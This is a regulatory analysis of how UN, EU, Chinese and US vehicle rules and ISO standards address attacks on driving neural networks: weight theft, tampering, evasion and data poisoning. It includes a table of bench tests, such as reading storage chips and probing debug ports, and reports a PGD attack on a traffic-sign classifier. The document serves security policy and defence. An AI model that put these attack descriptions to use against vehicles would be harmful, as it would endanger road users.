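Paragraph 5.1.2 of Regulation 155 requires the authority or technical service to test a vehicle by sampling. The sampling must be "focused but not limited to" risks that the risk assessment rated as high. The manufacturer writes that assessment and so strongly influences what the authority tests.

Suppose a carmaker considers only the first attacker to break into its driving computer, and therefore gives extraction of the weights a risk value of 1 and tampering a 2, both of which are low. A technical service with two days for tests will probably spend them on something like remote access to the brakes. That is sensible, but it means nobody checks whether the driving model deserved its low ratings.

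Italy's procedure also narrows the testing. The technical service uses the risk analysis and existing results from the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory to choose which physical tests to repeat. If the manufacturer never tried to copy the model's weights, there is no such test to repeat. The technical service can still go further, because the regulation does not limit it to high risks and the guidelines call for particular attention to Annex 5. Outside experts normally assist it.

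Two days would be enough for some useful tests of a driving model, if the manufacturer supplied a spare control unit and the original model file:

| Test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Offer the car an update in which one weight has changed but the signature has not | Whether the car checks the signature before installation |
| Change one weight in the storage chip and restart the unit | Whether the car checks the model again at start-up |
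| Offer an older model with its genuine signature | Whether the car blocks downgrades |
| Read the storage chip on a bench and search for the original weights | Whether the manufacturer encrypted them |
| Connect to the debug port | Whether the manufacturer locked it |

These tests would show whether a protection is missing. They would provide little evidence of how long an existing one would withstand attack, because an attacker may spend months looking for the right moment to disturb a chip's power supply. The authority has to rely on the manufacturer or the chip maker for that evidence.

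### What other authorities can see

An authority that overlooks the driving model affects other countries too, because they have to accept its approvals. Other countries can comment on the authority's assessment methods and study individual approvals. The authority must upload each approval and its supporting documents to DETA, the shared UN database, within 14 days.

Twenty-three authorities had uploaded about 153,300 approvals to DETA by late 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which also reports that Austria has complained to WP.29 about incomplete information in some records. Even a complete record might not help much, because the regulation lets a manufacturer keep additional material itself and open it for inspection instead of submitting it with the application. If the detailed risk assessment is among that material, an official abroad may find nothing in DETA about the driving model.

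Italy also requires applicants to declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, and that they have not applied for it elsewhere. This makes it harder to take a rejected design to a more lenient country, but it doesn't stop a carmaker from applying in the lenient country first.

WP.29 has tried to make the audits more uniform. In March 2026 it backed an amendment to the 1958 Agreement requiring technical services that audit management systems to comply with ISO/IEC 17021, a standard for bodies that do such audits (GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025)). This should improve how auditors work, but the amendment covers management systems in general and adds no expertise in neural networks.

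### One authority for both examinations

The May 2026 version of Germany's proposal for a single authority would require an authority to refuse approval if another authority had issued the CSMS certificate, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026).

The industry objected to the proposal. OICA, CLEPA and EME's *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*, which comments on the proposal despite its title, points out that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation. According to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, British comments in April had added that no such rule exists for ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the common standards for quality and environmental management. In September, OICA, CLCCR and CLEPA's *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) warned that several authorities would approve the same system, and that the legal consequences would be unclear if someone challenged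 one of the certificates. It favoured letting authorities accept each other's certificates by mutual agreement.

GRVA nevertheless adopted an amended version of the proposal later that month. WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027.

The change could help protect driving models. An authority that has audited a carmaker knows, for example, whether its risk method counts only harm to road users. When the same authority assesses a car, it can check whether the analysis omits the theft of model weights for that reason. An authority that receives someone else's certificate may see only that the company passed. The industry's objection is still serious, since a carmaker that uses four authorities could face four audits of the same procedures, and few people can carry out such audits. The proposal also does not change what an authority must check, so even a better-informed authority would still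 have to think of checking the model.

### How suppliers are assessed

The approval authority relies on the carmaker's evidence about its suppliers, so it may never deal directly with the company that trained the driving model. A carmaker does not meet Italy's criteria if its relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. It can support its case with certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management, or TISAX, a scheme for sharing the results of information security assessments.

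These certificates concern how a company protects its information, so they could be useful for a supplier of driving models. An assessment that covers the supplier's training servers can address theft of a model before it reaches any car, but the carmaker would have to check that those servers are covered.

The guidelines also acknowledge that a carmaker will struggle to pass requirements on beyond its suppliers' own suppliers. A firm that trains a network for the maker of the driving computer is already a supplier's supplier, and the data centre it rents is one level further down.

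Carmakers can also have a supplier's development processes assessed. The German industry association's model for this is VDA's *Automotive SPICE Process Reference and Assessment Model for Cybersecurity Engineering* (2025), which supplements Automotive SPICE, a model for assessing how automotive suppliers develop their products. The rating guidelines from VDA (2024) cover six processes:

- choosing suppliers, including the criteria for their cybersecurity
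- managing cybersecurity risks
- drawing up cybersecurity requirements
- implementing them
- verifying the measures that treat the risks
- validating those measures

Here the assessor examines how the supplier works and does not attack the product. For a perception network, the result depends largely on the second process. If the supplier's risk management never identified the theft of weights as a risk, the supplier will have no related requirement to implement or protection to verify. It might still get a good rating, because it dealt properly with every risk it found.

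### Fifty requirements for neural networks

The BSI, ZF and TÜV Informationstechnik instead examined a neural network directly. They proposed 50 requirements, starting from established safety and security standards. Alagarswamy and colleagues extracted the parts relevant to AI and reworded or extended them for neural networks.

One of the standards, for instance, recommends comparing a system with the model engineers made of it before they built it. This is difficult with a neural network because nobody can read its behaviour from its weights. The corresponding requirement, number 33, therefore calls for an explanation of the network's decisions to make the comparison possible.

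The team sorted the requirements by whether they apply to the whole system or only to its AI part, and then by the safety levels of ISO 26262, which run from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest. The level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well a driver can control it and how badly it could injure someone. At each level, a requirement is "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended", so an auditor can look up a function's level and get a list of what to check.

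The classification works well for errors that cause crashes but poorly for model theft, because copying a network injures nobody directly and so has no obvious place on a scale of injuries.

### The trial audit

To choose a driving function on which to try out the requirements, the team compared ten by safety relevance, complexity, exposure to attack, resource demand and similarity to other functions. Lane keeping, detecting road users and showing traffic signs to the driver made the shortlist. The team chose traffic signs because that function was the simplest, although the other two matter more for safety.

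The team trained ResNet-18, a widely used type of network, to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The network received images already cropped to the sign, as it would from a separate detector in a car. The team assumed that the function might be classed as ASIL A if another system used its output to regulate the car's speed. They then audited the network against three requirements.

| Requirement | Check | Result |
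|---|---|---|
| 7: performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79%: fail |
| 7, with an attack as the worst case | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack | About 21%: fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data must be independent | Review of code, documentation and data | Pass |
| 33: the network's decisions must be explained | Highlighting the parts of 60 images per class that most influenced the answer | Pass |

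Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related to the Basic Iterative Method and also changes an image in many small steps. The team limited the change to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, the attack could shift each one by almost a third of its range, which a person would easily see. A result of 21% under such a strong attack is less alarming than it sounds. Alagarswamy and colleagues also point out that the attack altered the image files, and that attacks on real objects, such as a sticker on a sign, are a greater threat and more important to test. The rain result may be more worrying, since heavy rain is common in Germany and occurs without an attacker. But the rain was also simulated, and the team had trained the network without varying the images to prepare it for bad weather.

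The pass on requirement 33 is weaker evidence. The highlighted regions were mostly in the centre of the image, and the team concluded that the network was relying on the sign. But the images were cropped around the signs, so almost any network that had learned something useful would rely on the centre.

The audit's result also depends on thresholds that someone has to choose. The team used 90% only as an example and left the real values to experts. A manufacturer that justified a threshold of 75% would have passed the rain test with the same network. Regulation 155 has a similar weakness, but outsiders can at least see and dispute the audit's thresholds.

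### Does any of the 50 requirements concern secrecy?

None of the three requirements that Alagarswamy and colleagues print calls for keeping the model's weights secret. They describe the full set as addressing performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, and such a duty fits under none of these. They mention model extraction only in their overview of known threats.

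Requirement 7 comes closest, because its worst-case conditions can include side-channel attacks, such as measuring a chip's electromagnetic field. But it concerns only the system's performance. Recovering the weights this way doesn't change how the network works, so the car would still pass.

An audit can increase the risk that a model is stolen. An auditor normally needs access to a network's internals to run a PGD attack or to compute which parts of an image influenced its output. Either the manufacturer hands over the weights or the auditor works on the manufacturer's computers. The second option is safer for the weights, but the auditor must then verify that the network under test is the one in the car. Comparing the tested network's hash with the one in the manufacturer's software register would help.

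### From the trial to a guideline

The trial was preparation for a second project, AIMobilityAudit, which was to apply the requirements, methods and tools to two driving functions. In eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, Silke Bargstädt-Franke of the BSI said that testing standards for this technology "cannot be developed on paper". ZF's AI laboratory was to carry out the second project by September 2024, again with TÜV Informationstechnik and with the BSI as client, according to B2B Cyber Security. The project was to produce concrete test criteria that could later become part of vehicle safety tests.

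Alagarswamy and colleagues hoped to turn their results into a formal technical guideline that standards bodies could use as a blueprint. The BSI presented such a guideline to GRVA in January 2025. Its title describes "process guidelines" for deriving and evaluating AI security requirements, which suggests a method for deciding what to test in a given system more than a fixed list of tests. Such a method could cover the secrecy of the weights if its users treated theft as a threat.

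The agenda on GlobalAutoRegs shows that GRVA received the guideline for an exchange of views, alongside a paper on evaluating and certifying automated transport systems that contain AI. The guideline did not come with a proposal to change Regulation 155. An authority may borrow ideas from it, but no manufacturer has to follow it to get its cars approved.

### Certifying the model as a component

In June 2026 Wallace Ruiz of DEKRA proposed certifying AI components under SESIP, a scheme from the industry association GlobalPlatform for evaluating the security of parts used in connected devices. A laboratory tests a precisely defined component against a list of security functions, at one of five levels of rigour.

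Under Wallace Ruiz's proposal, a laboratory could evaluate the model's weights and secure storage, the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, its interfaces, its software dependencies, and the mechanisms for updating and retraining it. Nothing in Italy's forms comes nearly as close to the weights. Ruiz argues that SESIP suits AI because systems that keep changing may be difficult to evaluate fully under Common Criteria, a more elaborate international scheme. Certificates can also build on one another, so a laboratory would not have to retest a chip's secure boot if it was already certified.

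The scheme is not ready for this. Wallace Ruiz lists what it still needs:

- security requirements written specifically for AI
- rules for examining a model's life cycle, retraining, resistance to adversarial attacks and dependencies
- a catalogue of methods for attacking AI
- a way to handle updates to the model and the software that runs it, including changes from retraining

Updates may be the hardest of these for a driving model. A certificate applies to the configuration the laboratory evaluated. If a carmaker retrains its network every few months and the laboratory takes about as long to evaluate it, the certificate will usually describe a model the cars no longer run.

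In one sample requirement from Wallace Ruiz, a specified kind of attack that changes the input by no more than a specified amount must not raise the network's prediction error above a specified limit. At level 2, the laboratory would use random changes or publicly available tools. Level 3 would require the best current attacks for the field, and levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments that the network is robust.

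The German traffic-sign network, for example, would fail a test with PGD as the attack, 0.3 as the limit and 10% as the error boundary, because it was wrong about 79% of the time. It might pass at the same limit if the laboratory used only random changes, which are usually far less effective than an attack computed from the network's own gradients. This is a good reason to write the catalogue of attacks before issuing certificates.

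The sample requirement covers evasion, but Wallace Ruiz offers no equivalent for theft. He describes model theft as a breach of the confidentiality of a model's parameters, yet his security objective for AI models mentions only tampering and unauthorised modification. A separate objective on confidential data could cover the weights if the evaluation counted them as sensitive data. An explicit requirement would be safer, for example that an attacker who owns the device and has a month and specialised equipment must not be able to obtain the weights in readable form. A laboratory could test this much as it tests whether a chip protects its keys.

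DEKRA is a testing company, so it would benefit from a new kind of certificate. But the proposal would also solve a problem for carmakers and authorities, who cannot easily judge how well a supplier has protected its model. A carmaker could present the certificate as evidence that it manages supplier risks, and the authority would not need its own specialists in attacking neural networks. Regulation 155 does not require such a certificate, so for now a supplier would probably pay for one only if its customers asked for it.

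## Which other laws and standards name attacks on AI in vehicles?

The EU's AI Act names data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but it does not apply directly to cars that need type approval. New UN rules on automated driving will apply to some of those cars, but the rules mainly concern whether the system drives safely, and copying a model's weights does not affect how the car drives. China regulates vehicle software without singling out neural networks, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

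### The UN rules on automated driving

*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that WP.29 adopted identical requirements for automated driving under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, which requires members to accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that does not require this and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Neither regulation covers driver assistance, so the driving models in most cars sold today are outside both.

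Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, which started the usual six-month period for objections. The global regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each party should start that process for all or part of the text or explain in writing why it cannot.

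A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, then monitor its cars in use and report incidents. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, says the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

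A safety case can cover an attack on the driving model if the manufacturer treats the attack as foreseeable. If someone put a sticker on a stop sign and an automated car drove through the junction and hit another car, the manufacturer would probably have to report the crash and look for the cause. Tampering and data poisoning can come to light in the same way, because they change how a car drives. Copying the model doesn't change how the car drives, so monitoring wouldn't detect a thief taking the weights from a scrapped robotaxi.

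The global regulation contains provisions on cyber security and software. The UN's cyber task force reviewed them in April 2026, alongside the UN's existing recommendations on those subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The review was on the agenda again in September, after WP.29 had adopted the rules.

A guidance document will explain both sets of rules, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One proposed passage explains which cyber incidents a manufacturer must report. An earlier version listed a compromised safety-relevant control unit and a manipulated control channel. The replacement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers "any cybersecurity threat identified" to such a unit and aligns the reports with Regulation 155 where it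 applies.

The new wording is broader because a threat can exist before anyone has attacked a car. A published method for reading a driving computer's memory might count as a threat, even if the researchers only wanted to copy the model. The manufacturer could argue that copying does not endanger the unit's safety function, and the proposed wording does not settle that question.

### What the automated-driving rules leave for later

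In a December 2025 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), carmakers and suppliers tried to clarify the draft global regulation's statement on the use of AI. After the vote, governments were still discussing how to treat neural networks. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan is concerned that people cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision, reproduce what it did or find the cause of an accident.

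Those safety concerns also matter for security. An investigator who cannot explain why a network failed to brake will struggle to tell whether someone altered it or it made a mistake on its own, unless the investigator can compare its hash with the one the manufacturer recorded.

The Netherlands suggested an AI management system alongside the existing management systems for safety, cyber security and updates. It would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use, and is meant to avoid both AI-specific product tests and re-approval of every model update. An auditor could address the risk of poisoning by asking where the training pictures came from and who was able to change them. The summary of the proposal does not mention keeping the model's weights secret.

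Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered approving automated driving systems separately from the car. A company that builds the whole system could then deal directly with an authority instead of going through each carmaker. They warn in their paper that requirements would be hard to divide, that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. All three problems would affect a supplier that wants to keep its driving model secret from its customer.

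The safety case also creates a secrecy problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected that a safety case exposes design choices and years of proprietary work. Authorities, technical services and independent reviewers may all see the safety case, and it could leak from any of them.

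Disclosing a safety case carries a real risk, although the Alliance also has an interest in disclosing less. A safety case doesn't have to contain the model's weights, but it may describe the network's structure or the computer's protections. The example scale in ISO/SAE 21434 gives harder attacks more points, and an attack that needs confidential knowledge gets seven more than one that needs only public knowledge. If a leak lowered an attack's total from 20 points to 13, its feasibility rating would rise from low to high.

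### Two UN groups and one missing subject

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*, GRVA agreed in January 2023 that the cyber task force "shall" address the cyber risks related to AI. Canada's expert had suggested continuing the discussion in the task force because of the risk from AI-related vulnerabilities, and OICA's expert had replied that AI went beyond cyber security.

The task force found nothing specific to AI that it should deliver. In September 2026 it reported four current activities to GRVA: vehicles built in stages, the choice of approval authority, approval of components, and software identification. GlobalAutoRegs lists nothing on AI among them.

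OICA, the carmakers' association, told GRVA in May 2023 that existing regulations still worked for the way carmakers were using machine learning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised the practice OICA described, in which developers test a model, freeze it and then install it. Freezing makes a model easier to protect against tampering, but does not protect it against copying or poisoning.

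In March 2025 WP.29 set up a separate working group on AI, which Britain and Germany had proposed. It was to review the literature, write best-practice guidance, report back and then consider whether more work was needed. The EU's representative insisted that the result should not prejudge later regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The group's draft reference document, which would not be binding, covers driving models more directly than Regulation 155 does. It defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", which in practice means neural networks, and its examples include perception, planning and end-to-end driving.

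The draft grew out of a catalogue of risks. The April 2026 version listed 23 risks, sorted by stage from a system's specification to its use on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The published summaries name only one of the four attacks, data poisoning. A later draft added "lack of robustness" under model training, which could include evasion if read broadly. No summary mentions model theft.

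The omission fits the catalogue's purpose, which is to explain how AI can compromise safety. Theft could still have been covered under the six organisational risks that Britain proposed in April. One of these is poor management of the AI supply chain, and a supplier that leaves weights on an unprotected server would be an obvious example. The group does list cyber security among its lower-priority uses of AI, but this refers to AI that detects attacks on the car.

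The draft AI reference document that went to WP.29 in June 2026 takes some of its risk-management practices from Regulations 155 and 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. This makes sense for updates and general security, but it doesn't help with model theft, because Annex 5 of Regulation 155 has a row on stolen software and nothing on neural networks. The AI group can reasonably assume that the cyber task force is handling attacks, since GRVA gave it that job, but the task force has worked on other things.

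The draft can still change, because WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year and the formal document is not due until June 2027. The group is restructuring the text and in September circulated a form for change requests, on which requesters give the existing wording, the new wording and a reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A government that wanted an entry on stolen weights could argue that the theft is a safety issue, and so within the group's subject, because a thief can use the weights to prepare evasion attacks.

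### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, names attacks on AI much more explicitly. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, which covers tampering. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (corrupting ready-made components used in training), evasion and "confidentiality attacks".

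The Act does not define a confidentiality attack. Reading the weights from a chip is a clear example, because it discloses something secret. Imitating a model from its outputs is less clear, because the imitator may see only what the system shows every user. It is also unclear whether the phrase "third parties" covers someone who alters the driving model in their own car, although owners are among the attackers a carmaker has most reason to expect.

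Elsewhere, the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect them against cyberattack. The recital that explains this duty mentions model theft and securing the weights. EU legislators evidently knew how to write a rule that protects weights, but this one does not cover a network trained only to drive a car, because such a network is not a general-purpose model.

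The EU AI Act does not apply to driving models in the ordinary way, because vehicles already have their own approval laws (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Nearly all of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, therefore have no direct effect on these models, though most would otherwise count as high-risk because a failure can injure people. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for connected products, also excludes vehicles under type approval.

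Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the two main vehicle regulations. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. It is an obvious place for such rules because the Commission adopted it under one of the provisions that the AI Act amends. The Commission could add a requirement there to protect a driving model's weights, or it could take Article 15 into account and conclude that Regulation 155 is enough.

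Taylor Wessing found no drafts of such rules in March 2025. For now, the EU's technical requirements on cyberattacks against vehicles refer to Regulation 155, according to an EU delegated act on access to vehicle diagnostics. That act concerns repair information, not AI.

The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not close the gap either. For high-risk systems, they would mainly postpone the date on which the duties begin. This matters little to carmakers, because Article 15 does not bind them directly.

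### Two voluntary standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI and safety in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which addresses hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. It applies directly to driving models, and the UN's AI group uses it as a source for managing the risks in the group's catalogue.

The standard covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors and limitations, so its help against attackers is mostly a side effect. Careful checks on training data might catch a batch of mislabelled traffic signs, whether the labels were wrong by accident or through sabotage, but they are less likely to catch poisoning designed to look normal. Safety engineers following the standard would have nothing to correct after a model was stolen, because copying a model does not make it behave unsafely.

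ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems in any industry, including poisoning, evasion and model theft. It reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. It is voluntary, and it does not cover attackers who buy a control unit from a scrapyard, whom vehicle engineers have to consider.

The standard could still influence approvals under Regulation 155, which covers imitating a model from its outputs only through the general duty to consider other relevant risks. Once an international standard describes that attack, a manufacturer can hardly claim not to know about it. An approval authority could ask which of the standard's threats the manufacturer had considered.

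### China's mandatory standards

GB 44495-2024 is China's binding counterpart to Regulation 155. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cyber security management system, but it adds technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and stored data, with test methods. A Chinese test laboratory therefore has more specific criteria to apply than a European technical service that has to decide what "proportionate" means.

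The standard does not name attacks on neural networks, but it requires protection against unauthorised changes to critical data in the car, such as brake parameters and airbag thresholds. Like the similar row in Annex 5, this requirement should cover a driving model's weights. The secrecy requirements mainly cover cryptographic keys and personal data, so a manufacturer could comply without encrypting its driving model.

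A second mandatory standard, GB 44721, covers Level 3 automated driving systems, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The industry ministry had said in June that China's rules would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, Xinhua reported in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

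If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must bring the car to a state of minimal risk, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. This limits the harm from a malfunctioning neural network, whether the cause is a fault or an attacker. It helps less if the manoeuvre relies on the same network to find a gap in the traffic.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for vehicle cybersecurity. NHTSA's voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), names evasion fairly clearly. It advises manufacturers to consider manipulated sensor signals, including altered road signs and inputs that cause machine-learning systems to make false detections. These examples seem more current than the one in Annex 5, a magnet beside a gearbox sensor.

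NHTSA is updating its separate guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027. The GlobalAutoRegs summary lists 15 possible chapters, from work zones to crashworthiness. None is specifically about cybersecurity, although a chapter on safety management or fleet monitoring could include it.

One binding US rule restricts driving models by their origin. The 2025 Commerce Department rule bars automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. It addresses the concern that a hostile government could use the software to spy on cars or interfere with them, a form of supply-chain tampering. A model from an American company complies even if the company protects it poorly.

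The global regulation may not change this quickly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. A management system that an auditor must judge does not fit self-certification well. The Alliance suggests putting documentation duties in a different kind of regulation, with audits but no approval before sale.

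This objection is stronger against a copy of Regulation 155 than against a narrow rule on driving models. A narrow rule such as "The weights must not be readable from the storage chip" is objective, and a laboratory can test it in a day or two. It is harder to say whether it would count as a safety rule, because that depends on how much stolen weights help someone deceive other cars.

### What became of the 2021 recommendations

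In a 2021 survey for ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues recommended regular security checks of AI models and data throughout their life, and continuous risk assessment that uses intelligence on new threats. They also recommended AI security policies across the supply chain, security built in from the design stage, and better preparation for incidents involving AI.

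Regulation 155 requires much of this for vehicles in general, but WP.29 adopted it before the survey appeared, so the survey can't have led to the regulation.

The parts specific to AI have made less progress. Regulation 185 will require monitoring and a safety case, but its published summaries describe no duty to test a model against deliberate attacks. The BSI's guideline offers a method for such tests, but authorities don't have to use it. Britain included AI supply-chain security in its proposal for the UN catalogue, but the idea went no further. For incidents, the draft guidance would have manufacturers report threats against a control unit, but it has no separate category for a stolen or poisoned model.

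### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding on carmakers? | Attacks on AI that it names | Does it reach a driving model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Where national law requires it, from 30 January 2027 at the earliest | None in the published summaries | Yes, as part of an automated driving system |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Only through national law | None in the published summaries | Yes, as part of an automated driving system |
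| Draft guidance on both | No | None; a proposed passage covers threats to control units in general | Indirectly, through the control unit |
| Draft UN reference document on AI | No | Poisoning; perhaps evasion, under robustness | Yes, explicitly |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly, for vehicles under type approval | Tampering, evasion and poisoning; extraction as a confidentiality attack | Only if the Commission carries it into vehicle rules |
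| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Concerns errors and limitations more than attacks | Yes, explicitly |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | Extraction, evasion and poisoning | Yes, like any AI system |
| China, GB 44495-2024 | Yes | None; covers tampering with software and critical data in general | Yes, as software or data |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Yes, from July 2027 for new types | None in the published summary | Yes, in Level 3 and Level 4 systems |
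| NHTSA best practices | No | Evasion | Yes, through the sensors |
| US Commerce Department rule | Yes | None; restricts software by origin | Yes, in automated driving systems |
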